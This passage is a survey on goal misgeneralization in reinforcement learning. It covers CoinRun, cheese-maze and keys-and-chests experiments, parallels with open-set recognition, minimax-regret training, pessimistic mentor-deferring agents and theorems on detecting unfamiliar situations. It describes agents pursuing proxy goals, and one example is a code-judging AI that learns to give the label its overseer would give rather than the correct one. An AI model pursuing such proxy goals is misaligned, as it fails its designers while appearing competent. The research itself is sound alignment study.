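Evidence that networks represent unfamiliar inputs with familiar features comes mainly from image classifiers. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that the standard way of detecting novel objects with a deep network mostly measures the absence of familiar features, and that the network has few features that respond to the novelty itself. In one test, they trained a network on six of the ten classes in a standard image collection and counted the features active above a threshold. Images from the six known classes activated about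 10 features on average, and images from the other four activated about 6.

In a second experiment, they blurred the main object in each picture to find out which features depended on it. Across 857 pictures from classes absent from training, weak responses from the features that normally signal an object's presence explained virtually all the variation in novelty scores. In the highest-scoring picture, these features lowered the top class score by 6.2 points, and all the other features together lowered it by about 1.3.

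If policies work like these classifiers, a moved coin would be hard to detect. The test level still has its ledges, enemies, end wall and coin. Hardly any familiar feature is missing, so an alarm based on missing features would probably not go off.

A classifier can also lose the relevant information by giving it too little weight. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that the small weights a classifier learns help separate the known classes but also discard information that would separate known from unknown. Their method recovers some of this information by combining the features from before and after the weighting, and it significantly outperforms earlier methods.

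Something similar may have happened with the coin. Once a network can recognise the end wall, the coin next to it doesn't help predict reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, a part of the training set-up that estimates future reward, gave much the same estimates whether or not a coin was visible. This doesn't show where in the network information about the coin is lost, or that the same happens in the policy, which learned a somewhat different proxy from the critic's.

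The analogy with open-set recognition is closest for perception, which shares that field's main weakness. If a level with a moved coin has the same features as a training level, the open-space risk measured on those features can be zero even though the agent runs the wrong way.

### Closed goals

For goals, open space should mean the situations where goals that fit the training record disagree about what to do, rather than the situations far from the training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines the relevant kind of fit by calling a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. That definition compares whole policies, but the idea can also be applied to single situations.

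In a corridor 10 units long, with an agent at position *p* and a coin at position *c*, every situation is a point in a 10-by-10 square. In training, the agent starts anywhere but the coin is always at the right-hand end, so all training situations lie along the edge of the square where *c* is 10. Two goals fit the training data perfectly. "Reach the end" always calls for moving right, while "reach the coin" calls for moving right if the coin is to the agent's right and left if it is to the agent's left.

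Suppose we count situations within 1 unit of a training situation as near. Then 90% of the square is open space, and the risk by the first formula is 0.9 for both goals. But the goals disagree only where the coin is behind the agent, which is half the square. Call this region *A*, and replace $\mathcal{O}$ with it:

$$R_{A}(\pi)=\frac{\int_{A} f(s)\,ds}{\int_{S_o} f(s)\,ds}$$

The risk is now 0.5 for a policy that always acts and zero for one that stops whenever the coin is behind it. The coin-seeking policy also has a risk of 0.5. That seems right for a measure of risk, since nothing in training supported the policy's choice, even though it happens to be what the designers wanted.

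The two kinds of open space overlap only partly. An alarm based on distance would go off in 90 of the square's 100 units of area. In 40.5 of those units, both goals lead to the same move, so the agent could safely continue. The alarm would also miss half a unit close to the training edge, where the coin is just behind the agent and the goals lead to different moves.

This version has a serious gap, because it leaves open which goals to include. "Reach the coin, unless it is in the left half of the corridor, in which case stand still" also fits the training record. If we admit every goal that fits, at least two of them will disagree in any situation outside training, and the policy can avoid all risk only by stopping whenever anything is new. Shah and colleagues face the same difficulty with their suggestion to represent all the functions that do well in training and defer to humans where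 these disagree. They warn that requiring unanimity may make such a system too conservative, while averaging over the functions makes it depend heavily on the weights chosen in advance.

Some agents already reject goals in a narrower sense. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses planning agents that generate and evaluate their own targets, and explains that an estimator able to reject bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization. It proposes making the estimator better at judging whether the agent can reach a target. This should help with impossible targets, but not with unintended targets that the agent can reach, such as the right-hand end of a CoinRun level.

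### Deciding that a policy has a goal

Treating goals as classes assumes that a policy has a goal. Langosco and colleagues decide whether it does by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, one that treats the agent as seeking a goal and one that treats it as an unoptimised device. Shah and colleagues instead ask whether the behaviour amounts to performing some other task well.

Langosco and colleagues tested their comparison on a 20-by-20 grid. For the goal-seeking explanation, they treated every accessible square as an equally likely goal and modelled a walker that heads for its goal but sometimes makes a random move. They modelled a device as a fixed rule that reacts only to the type of cell in front of it, again with some random moves. In both cases they averaged over all possible rates of random moves. They then scripted four kinds of walk, each starting from a random square.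 In the table, a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Walk | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ (goal-seeking) | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ (device) | Probability that the walker is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Target moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless the walker happens on a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
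| Target moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The two explanations differ by 15.9 in log-probability for the walker that heads for the old place. If the logarithms are natural, goal-seeking makes that walker's path about eight million times more probable than the device does. The device is the better explanation for the walker that moves at random, by about 14 to 1.

The walker that finds the moved target and the walker that ignores it come out as equally goal-directed. The comparison establishes only that there is some goal, and the low reward shows that it isn't the intended one. To find out which goal it is, one can rank the candidates by how well each explains the path:

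$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

This ranking is also a closed-set classifier. The probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1 even if the walker has a goal that isn't listed. The device explanation works as a partial reject option, since a path that fits none of the listed goals may fit a fixed rule better. The lack of a full reject option hardly matters on a grid where every accessible square is listed. In CoinRun, a researcher who listed only "coin" and "end wall" would have missed "keep going right".

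Shah and colleagues also require that the model could have achieved the intended goal after a little tuning, so closed perception matters when classifying the failure. Suppose the CoinRun network still encodes the coin's position but gives it no weight. A little tuning should then be enough to send the agent to the coin, and the failure is goal misgeneralization under both definitions. Now suppose the network no longer encodes the coin's position and would need long retraining to recover it. Langosco and colleagues' definition still applies, because the path is goal-directed and the reward is low, but Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

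Neither definition explains why the agent stays competent when its goal goes wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that predicts the reward of each outcome. Moving the coin doesn't change gravity or the ledges, so the model of actions stays accurate and only the model of reward is wrong. Improving the model of actions could then make matters worse, because the agent would reach the wrong place more competently.

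The CoinRun agent has no such separate planning models, so for CoinRun this is an intuition. But it points to a difference from open-set recognition, where a classifier that labels a raccoon "dog" has no second skill that stays intact and furthers the mistake.

### An unknown class or a novel arrangement

The moved coin is also the wrong kind of novelty for most open-set methods. Mazumder and Liu (2022), in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, distinguish absolute novelty, something the agent has never seen before, from contextual novelty, a familiar thing in an unexpected context. For absolute novelty, they compare the latent representation *h*(*x*) of an input with the representation of each training class $D^i$ and keep the smallest difference:

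$$\mu(x)=\min_i\,\mu\big(h(x),\,h(D^i)\big)$$

The input is novel if this score reaches a threshold and one can assign the input to a new class. Contextual novelty instead arises when $P(x\mid Q)$, the probability of meeting *x* in context *Q*, is very low even though the agent has met *x* and *Q* separately.

The coin in the middle of a level is a clear case of contextual novelty. The agent has seen thousands of coins and the middles of thousands of levels, but never a coin in the middle of a level. A detector that checks each object against the known classes would find nothing new on the screen. Detecting the moved coin requires a model of where objects normally appear.

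Researchers also disagree about whether novelty belongs to the environment or to the agent. *NovPhy* (2023), a paper on a testbed for physical reasoning, reports definitions of both kinds. Langley defines novelty as a transformation of elements in the environment, and the listed examples include spatio-temporal transformations, which seem to cover a moved coin. DARPA's SAIL-ON research programme defines it as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. By that definition, whether a moved coin is novel depends on what the agent learned. A coin in the middle violates an assumption if the agent learned that coins are found at the end, but not if it only learned to run right, because it then has no assumption about coins.

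Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, make room for both views by defining novelty separately for the world, the observations and the agent. A state of the world $w'$ is a world novelty if it differs enough from every state *w* in the agent's experience *E*:

$$\min_{w\in E}\,\mathcal{D}_{w}(w,w')>\delta_w$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_w$ measures how dissimilar two states are for the task, and $\delta_w$ is a threshold. Observation novelty is defined the same way, but compares the agent's observations. Agent novelty occurs when the agent can't match an observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a special state for novel inputs. An observation that the agent matches to the *wrong* familiar state doesn't count as agent novelty.

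Boult and colleagues don't discuss CoinRun, but their definitions cover the moved coin if the measure of dissimilarity takes the coin's position into account. The moved coin is a world novelty even though no new object appears, because they count a change in probabilities as enough. It is also an observation novelty once the coin is on the screen. It isn't an agent novelty, because the policy has no state for "novel" and treats the level like any other. They call this combination ignored novelty. It can be harmless: if the coin happens to lie on the agent's path, the agent picks it up anyway, and the novelty would count as managed because it barely affects performance.

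A different measure of dissimilarity gives a different result. Boult and colleagues use the example of CartPole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. To compare two CartPole worlds, they put both in the same observed state, apply the same push and measure how far apart the next observations are. This measure detects a change in gravity, which the agent can't observe directly. By design, it doesn't count a different starting angle of the pole as a difference between worlds.

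Under this measure, a moved coin in CoinRun would count the same as a different starting angle. If two levels have the same visible layout, including the coin, the same move has the same result in both, because moving the coin doesn't change the game's physics. The dissimilarity is zero, so the moved coin isn't novel, yet the agent misses the entire reward. In the CartPole experiments, by contrast, moderate changes in gravity were novel by this measure, but a near-optimal agent that failed to adapt to them balanced the pole just as well as before.

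The framework handles this by measuring the loss a novelty causes, which it calls regret, separately from the novelty's dissimilarity. A novelty alarm can measure only dissimilarity. How well it predicts goal misgeneralization therefore depends on whether its designer chose a measure sensitive to the coin's position, and a designer who knew to do that could also have varied the position in training.

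*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) objects to defining novelty by experience, because two agents can then face the "same" novelty only if their experience is identical. This is a real drawback when ranking agents on a benchmark, but an advantage when studying goal misgeneralization. A level with a coin in the middle is a problem for an agent that has only seen coins at the end, and is ordinary for one that has seen them everywhere.

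### The explanation from underdetermined goals

Goal misgeneralization can already be explained without open space. The training record fits several goals, and the learner's biases help determine which one it learns. Shah and colleagues describe this as two settings of a network's parameters that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Chance, such as the network's random starting values, also affects which setting training produces.

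Langosco and colleagues connect this explanation with three older lines of research:

- Work on underspecification starts from the observation that a deep network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well, so practitioners may have to supply extra information to choose between them.
- Work on shortcut learning deals with networks that base their predictions on features that happen to work in training and fail elsewhere.
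- Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, has long faced the problem that different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Some of these differences are trivial, such as doubling every reward. Others would show up in the right situation, and goal misgeneralization can arise when the agent first meets that situation after training.

Unlike the analogy with open-set recognition, this explanation raises the question of which proxy the learner's biases favour, which researchers can measure. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that salient features of the training goal and the order of training stages shape what agents pursue in unfamiliar mazes. The explanation also doesn't require an unknown class, because two goals can call for different behaviour in the same arrangement of familiar objects.

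Underdetermination and closure mostly explain different things. Underdetermination explains how the agent could come to pursue the end of the level instead of the coin, and closure explains why it acts on that goal with no sign of doubt in situations where its training no longer supports it. They therefore have different remedies. Varying the coin's position in training removes the ambiguity, even if the agent still can't stop or ask. Adding an option to stop leaves the ambiguity in place but gives the agent an alternative when the two goals call for different actions.

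The two explanations do differ on when failures should occur. If distance from the training data is the cause, failures should become more common as situations become stranger. If underdetermined goals are the cause, failures should begin wherever the goals lead to different behaviour, even in situations very close to the training data, and a very strange level should cause no goal misgeneralization as long as the coin is at the end. The CoinRun result favours underdetermination, since the agent fails in levels where only the coin's position is new.

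Underdetermination is also the more general idea, because open-set recognition starts from a case of it. Correctly labelled dog pictures don't determine how far the label "dog" extends. A half-space and a slab can fit the pictures equally well, and ordinary training picks the half-space because of its own bias. Minimising open-space risk replaces that bias with a preference for the smaller region. This preference makes sense because the slab lies inside the half-space, so choosing it applies the label to less of the space.

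Goals don't differ in size this way. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" each prescribe a move in every situation in the corridor, so neither covers less than the other. The only way to cover less is to act where the two goals prescribe the same move and stop elsewhere. An agent that did so would never run away from the coin, but if the coin were one step behind it, it would stand still until somebody told it which goal was right.

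## Theorems on ambiguous goals and unknown situations

The agent in the corridor has to stand still because its training never included a situation where the two goals called for different moves. The obvious remedy is to include such situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when they are so rare that ordinary training can ignore them, and how a different training objective can prevent this.

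Their main theorems assume a finite set of levels, fixed in advance, and an agent that observes everything relevant about its current level. The designers can train the agent in any of these levels, and their reward correctly measures the intended goal in all of them. The designers don't have to know what the proxy goal is or which levels would expose it.

### Levels that distinguish two goals

The expected return $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the reward that policy π collects on average in level θ under goal *R*, with later rewards counting for less. Expected regret is how far this falls short of the best possible return in the same level:

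$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. A CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end is roughly non-distinguishing. A level is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a return on the intended goal more than *C* below the best possible. This can happen when the coin is halfway along the level.

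Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return over a fixed mixture of training levels. Real training never quite reaches the maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow it to produce any policy whose expected return is within ε of the maximum. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing. They prove in Theorem 1 that if α is no larger than ε, training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level.

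Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and that a policy passes training if its average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. A pure proxy-seeker does as well as possible in the other 99% of levels. Even if it earns nothing in the distinguishing 1%, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best, so it passes. If every level after training is distinguishing, with *C* at 0.9, the same policy's return is more than 0.9 below the best.

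The theorem shows only that training permits such a policy. Whether training produces it depends on the learner's biases, which the theorem doesn't cover. Keeping the share of distinguishing levels above the tolerance doesn't guarantee safety either. If 3% of levels are distinguishing but the proxy-seeker loses only half the return in each, its average shortfall is 0.015 and it still passes.

### Minimax regret

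The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. For each policy, an adversary chooses the mixture of levels that gives the highest expected regret, and the goal of training is to find the policy for which this maximum is lowest.

The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, with a worst-case regret of zero. With a tolerance of 0.02, minimax training therefore accepts only policies whose regret is at most 0.02 in every level. The proxy-seeker has a regret above 0.9 in some levels, and the adversary can choose those levels every time, so the proxy-seeker fails even if those levels make up one in a million of the original mixture.

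Theorem 2 follows because if regret is at most 0.02 in each level, its average is at most 0.02 over any mixture of levels, including the one the agent meets after training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that minimax training accepts any policy whose regret stays within the tolerance under every possible mixture.

Whether the adversary maximises regret or minimises return matters when some levels are unsolvable. Every policy earns nothing in an unsolvable level, so an adversary that minimises return could choose that level against any policy, and training would not favour a coin-seeker over a proxy-seeker. Regret in that level is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret ignores it.

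The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything. Suppose the coin is behind one of two closed doors and the agent has time to open only one. No policy can keep its worst-case regret below 0.5. A policy can therefore have a regret of 0.5 in another level, where the coin is in plain sight, and still count as minimax-optimal. The theorem for partly hidden levels adds this unavoidable regret to the tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective could fix the problem.

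### Tests in small mazes

To test the theorems, they built three environments in which a simulated mouse moves through a 13-by-13 maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach a dish that usually has the cheese on it. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good habit in non-distinguishing levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, but it wastes time in distinguishing levels, which have 10 keys and 3 chests.

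The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed mixture. Mice trained this way misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough to prevent this in Cheese on a Dish. The mice that missed the cheese still reached the corner or the dish, so they could navigate.

The two regret-based methods store 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train on them. One only replays levels from the original mixture, while the other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels in the mixture were distinguishing, with roughly twice the training time.

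Regret-based training failed when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The adversary had none to select, and the mice misgeneralized. ACCEL could prevent this only when the researchers let its edits turn non-distinguishing levels into distinguishing ones, which they had not allowed in the main experiments.

The other failure came from estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible return in a level. The usual estimate of that return is the best the agent has achieved there so far. In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so the estimate is too low and the level appears to have little regret. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. When an algorithm calculated the best return exactly, ACCEL succeeded in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.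 But this calculation is feasible only because the mazes are small.

### What if no available level distinguishes the goals?

Minimax training can protect against any change in the mixture of levels, but only within the set that the designers fixed in advance, which is itself a closed world. If a level generator can place the coin only at the right-hand end, the proxy-seeker has no regret in any level, so minimax training does not rule it out.

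As Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, the reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels, which are the unusual cases that designers are likely to have overlooked. The adversary could make a mistake in the reward more harmful by concentrating training on the levels where the mistake matters.

A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal if three assumptions hold. The first is that training may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. The second is that the training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and another one, so no training situation separates them. The third is that on some new distribution, every policy that is optimal for the other objective does very badly on the intended one.

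The proof constructs an agent that is optimal for the other objective everywhere. Because the two objectives have the same optimal policies in training, this agent is also optimal for the intended objective there, so training may produce it. On the new distribution it still pursues the other objective and does very badly on the intended one.

The paper applies this to an AI system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the training data fit both "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give". The two objectives require different labels when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

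The lemma's practical importance depends on its assumption that training may produce any optimal agent. Actual training has biases, and if they reliably favoured the intended goal, the assumption would be false and the lemma wouldn't apply. Without evidence about those biases, the designers have to add information, either by finding situations where the goals require different behaviour or by giving the agent someone to ask.

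### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an idealised agent that can defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent starts with a list of world models that each predict the observations and rewards that follow from any sequence of actions. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The list may be infinite, but it must contain a correct model of the environment.

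At each step, the agent ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the policy whose expected return is highest under the least favourable of these models:

$$\pi_t^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent has selected and $h_{<t}$ is the history so far. If even the best policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent defers to the mentor. Otherwise it samples one world model and one mentor model according to their probabilities, and defers if, under these models, the mentor would do better by more than a random margin.

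A simplified version of CoinRun, which Cohen and Hutter don't discuss, shows how a pessimistic agent handles an ambiguous goal. Suppose a single level is the agent's whole future, and that one world model gives reward for touching the coin and another for reaching the right-hand end. Both predict every training reward correctly, so training never changes the ratio between their probabilities. When the coin is halfway along, touching it ends the level and gives no reward under the "end" model, while running past it gives no reward under the "coin" model. Every plan has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent defers to the mentor.

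This works only if the agent considers both models. Suppose their prior probabilities are 0.96 for "end" and 0.04 for "coin". With β at 0.95, the "end" model alone meets the threshold, so the agent ignores the "coin" model and runs past the coin. With β at 0.98, it considers both and asks. The prior and β therefore determine which goals the agent includes, and choosing them raises the same problem as in the corridor example.

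Cohen and Hutter prove three things about their agent. In the long run, its policy earns at least as much as the mentor's would from the same point onwards. The probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. And if an event *E* has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes it, unless the mentor chooses the action that does. The probability that the agent respects precedent in this way is at least

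$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The proof relies on a modified copy of the true world model μ that makes the same predictions as μ until *E* happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no observation can favor μ over the copy. If β is high enough, the copy therefore stays among the models that the agent considers, and any plan that causes *E* looks worthless.

In the formula, $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the ratio of the twin's prior probability to the true model's, so the denominator is the twin's prior probability. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. With β at 0.95, the bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing. Observing the mentor for a long period first could raise the starting probabilities of both the true model and the twin.

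The designers don't have to describe *E* or recognise it as harmful, and *E* doesn't have to involve an unfamiliar object. For example, "passing a coin without touching it" is unprecedented for an agent whose training levels all end at the coin, so the theorem can cover a new arrangement of familiar objects that a test for unknown classes would miss. But the agent also avoids harmless things that nobody has done before.

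However, a pessimistic agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns ½. No matter how high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

Nobody can run this agent in a realistic environment, because tracking so many world models is computationally intractable. Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. The results about reward and deferring also give no deadline, so we can't use them to predict how many questions the agent will ask before it becomes independent.

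### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of world models with an assumption about similar situations. At each of *T* steps, an agent sees a situation *x* and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t* after taking action *y* in situation *x*. The product of these chances is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, and regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's.

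The assumption, which they call local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and *L* is a constant that sets how quickly advice loses its value with distance.

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means near-certain catastrophe where the mentor would have been perfectly safe. In their construction, situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into many small sections, and the agent can't infer the right action in one section from the right action in the one before. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* equal to 1, no single mistake adds more than one in 20,000 to the chance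 of catastrophe. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps is about one in 77,000.

To escape this result, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their algorithm then works as follows for two possible actions:

1. Keep a weight for each candidate policy in a finite list that approximates the class.
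2. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy according to the weights and look up the action it proposes.
4. Find the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked because a situation was unfamiliar, chose that same action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor. If not, take the action.

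Steps 2 and 3 limit the number of mistakes, and step 4 limits how bad each one can be. Step 4 resembles open-set recognition, with actions in place of classes. It accepts an action only near known examples of that action, much as a classifier with bounded open-space risk accepts a label only near known examples of the class.

If situations have *n* dimensions, regret shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, apart from a logarithm and constants, and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Regret and the share of steps with a question therefore both approach zero, but very slowly if *n* is large. Over a million steps in one dimension, the algorithm asks at random on 10% of them. In ten dimensions it asks at random on 72%, and $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ falls to 0.1 only after $10^{21}$ steps. The proof shows what is possible, but the number of questions is not yet practical for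 a human supervisor.

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore extend the guarantee to reward, in environments where some actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. Again, this takes many steps when there are many dimensions.

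Cohen and Hutter's result about reward compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. If the agent has already ruined everything, the mentor can't do any better, so the agent still compares well. The 2025 paper makes an important improvement by starting the agent and the mentor from the same state, so the comparison includes the damage the agent does.

Whether local generalization holds for goal misgeneralization depends on how one measures similarity. An agent might be standing on a ledge above a drop that it can't climb back up. It should jump if the coin is at the bottom, just below the edge, but not if the coin is a few pixels higher, on the ledge. The two screens are almost identical in pixels, yet jumping has very different consequences in each. *L* would therefore have to be enormous, and the guarantee weakens as *L* grows. A representation that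 greatly magnified the coin's position would avoid this, but choosing it takes the same foresight as choosing a good measure of novelty.

### Can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

Measuring distance to earlier examples is one way to decide that a situation is unfamiliar. A more general approach is to train a detector on familiar inputs and hope that it recognises novel ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) find a necessary condition for this kind of learning and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings. They add that some of the assumptions behind these results may not hold in practice.

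Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, look for assumptions that make OOD detection possible. Their detector trains only on examples from a familiar distribution and then has to tell inputs from that distribution apart from inputs from a novel one. It is given a list of possible pairs of distributions, but not which pair is the real one.

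Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. However many familiar examples the detector has seen, infinitely many pairs remain consistent with them, and novel inputs may lie in the gaps between the examples. The table shows what further assumptions achieve. In both the middle and right-hand columns, the detector becomes as accurate as one likes given enough examples, but we can say in advance how many it needs only in the right-hand column.

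| Assumption about familiar and novel inputs | Learnable eventually? | Learnable from a number of examples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than some known distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited diameter |
| They don't overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited diameter |
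| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the row above, and the familiar distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the familiar region has a limited diameter |

Several of the positive results use a method that calls an input familiar only if no pair consistent with the examples could make it novel. If the only assumption is that a gap of more than τ separates familiar and novel inputs, the method draws a ball of radius τ around each example and rejects everything outside the balls. Bendale and Boult used the same balls to define open space, but their radius was a matter of judgement, while here it comes from the assumption about the gap.

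In the corridor, if new situations can have the coin anywhere except the right-hand end, some of them are arbitrarily close to the training situations, so there is no gap between the two. If the coin is always at least one unit from that end in new situations, there is a gap, and a detector can learn to recognise them.

### Where the extra information comes from

The detection theorems don't involve goals, so an agent can use a detector that meets their assumptions to decide when to stop, but not what to do next. The lemma on ambiguous goals does not rule out the other positive results, because in those somebody supplies information about the intended goal that the original training lacked.

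With minimax regret, this information is a correct reward in levels that distinguish the goals, and the designers must have included those levels in the set. Cohen and Hutter's agent gets it from the mentor's actions and the rewards that follow, provided that its list contains the true world and it is pessimistic enough to keep considering the intended interpretation of the reward. Plaut and colleagues' agents also rely on the mentor's actions, along with a known class of policies and a measure of similarity under which the mentor's advice applies to similar situations.

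## Controlled experiments on the goals that agents learn

The theorems show when training can produce an agent with the wrong goal, but not which goal the agent will learn. Researchers have studied which goals agents learn by changing one thing in training and observing where the agent goes. Their results also help distinguish between the two explanations of goal misgeneralization. The closed-world explanation predicts that agents will fail more often in situations further from the training data. If the cause is underspecification, a little evidence that distinguishes the goals should fix the behaviour, even in situations far from that data.

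### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in how often the coin appeared at a random spot during training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin, and larger percentages reduced this further.

This sweep doesn't separate the two explanations, because the random training levels were of the same kind as the test levels, so a coin in the middle of a level was no longer new to agents trained on them. In a more informative version, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agents collected coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where no coin had appeared during training. Distance from the training positions hardly mattered once training had separated the coin from the end of the level, which is good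 evidence for underspecification.

It is less clear whether an agent trained only with coins at the end ignores them completely. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to such an agent, it earned nearly the same reward, so it had mostly been bumping into coins by accident. In Langosco and colleagues' version, agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so they may still have responded to it weakly.

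A little variation in training isn't always enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged that region. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A plausible reason is that going to the corner and looking around still works well when the cheese is never far away. The regret-based training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested addresses this by concentrating on the levels where such a habit loses the most reward.

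Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that a trained maze-solver of this kind pursues different goals in different contexts, heading for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others. "Go to the corner" is therefore also too simple a description of what such a network learns, though an observer who watched only a few mazes could easily have credited the agent with a single goal. The researchers identified eleven channels in the network that track the location of one of its goals, and could partly steer the agent by changing them.

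### Keys, shields and trees

In the CoinRun and corner experiments, the proxy fits the original training levels perfectly. In Keys and Chests, where only opening chests earns reward, the proxy of collecting keys is only roughly right. In Langosco and colleagues' version, training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

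The agent's response to those displayed keys is a good example of extending a familiar response too far, since the agent cannot pick them up again. But underspecification explains why the agent pursued keys in the first place. When chests were plentiful, an agent pursuing keys and one pursuing open chests would have done almost equally well.

Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure by changing only the length of the game. Their agent moved around a grid, earning reward for collecting apples and losing it to monsters that chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Later in the longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed every monster, but it continued to collect shields at the expense of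 apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the monster-free stage and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

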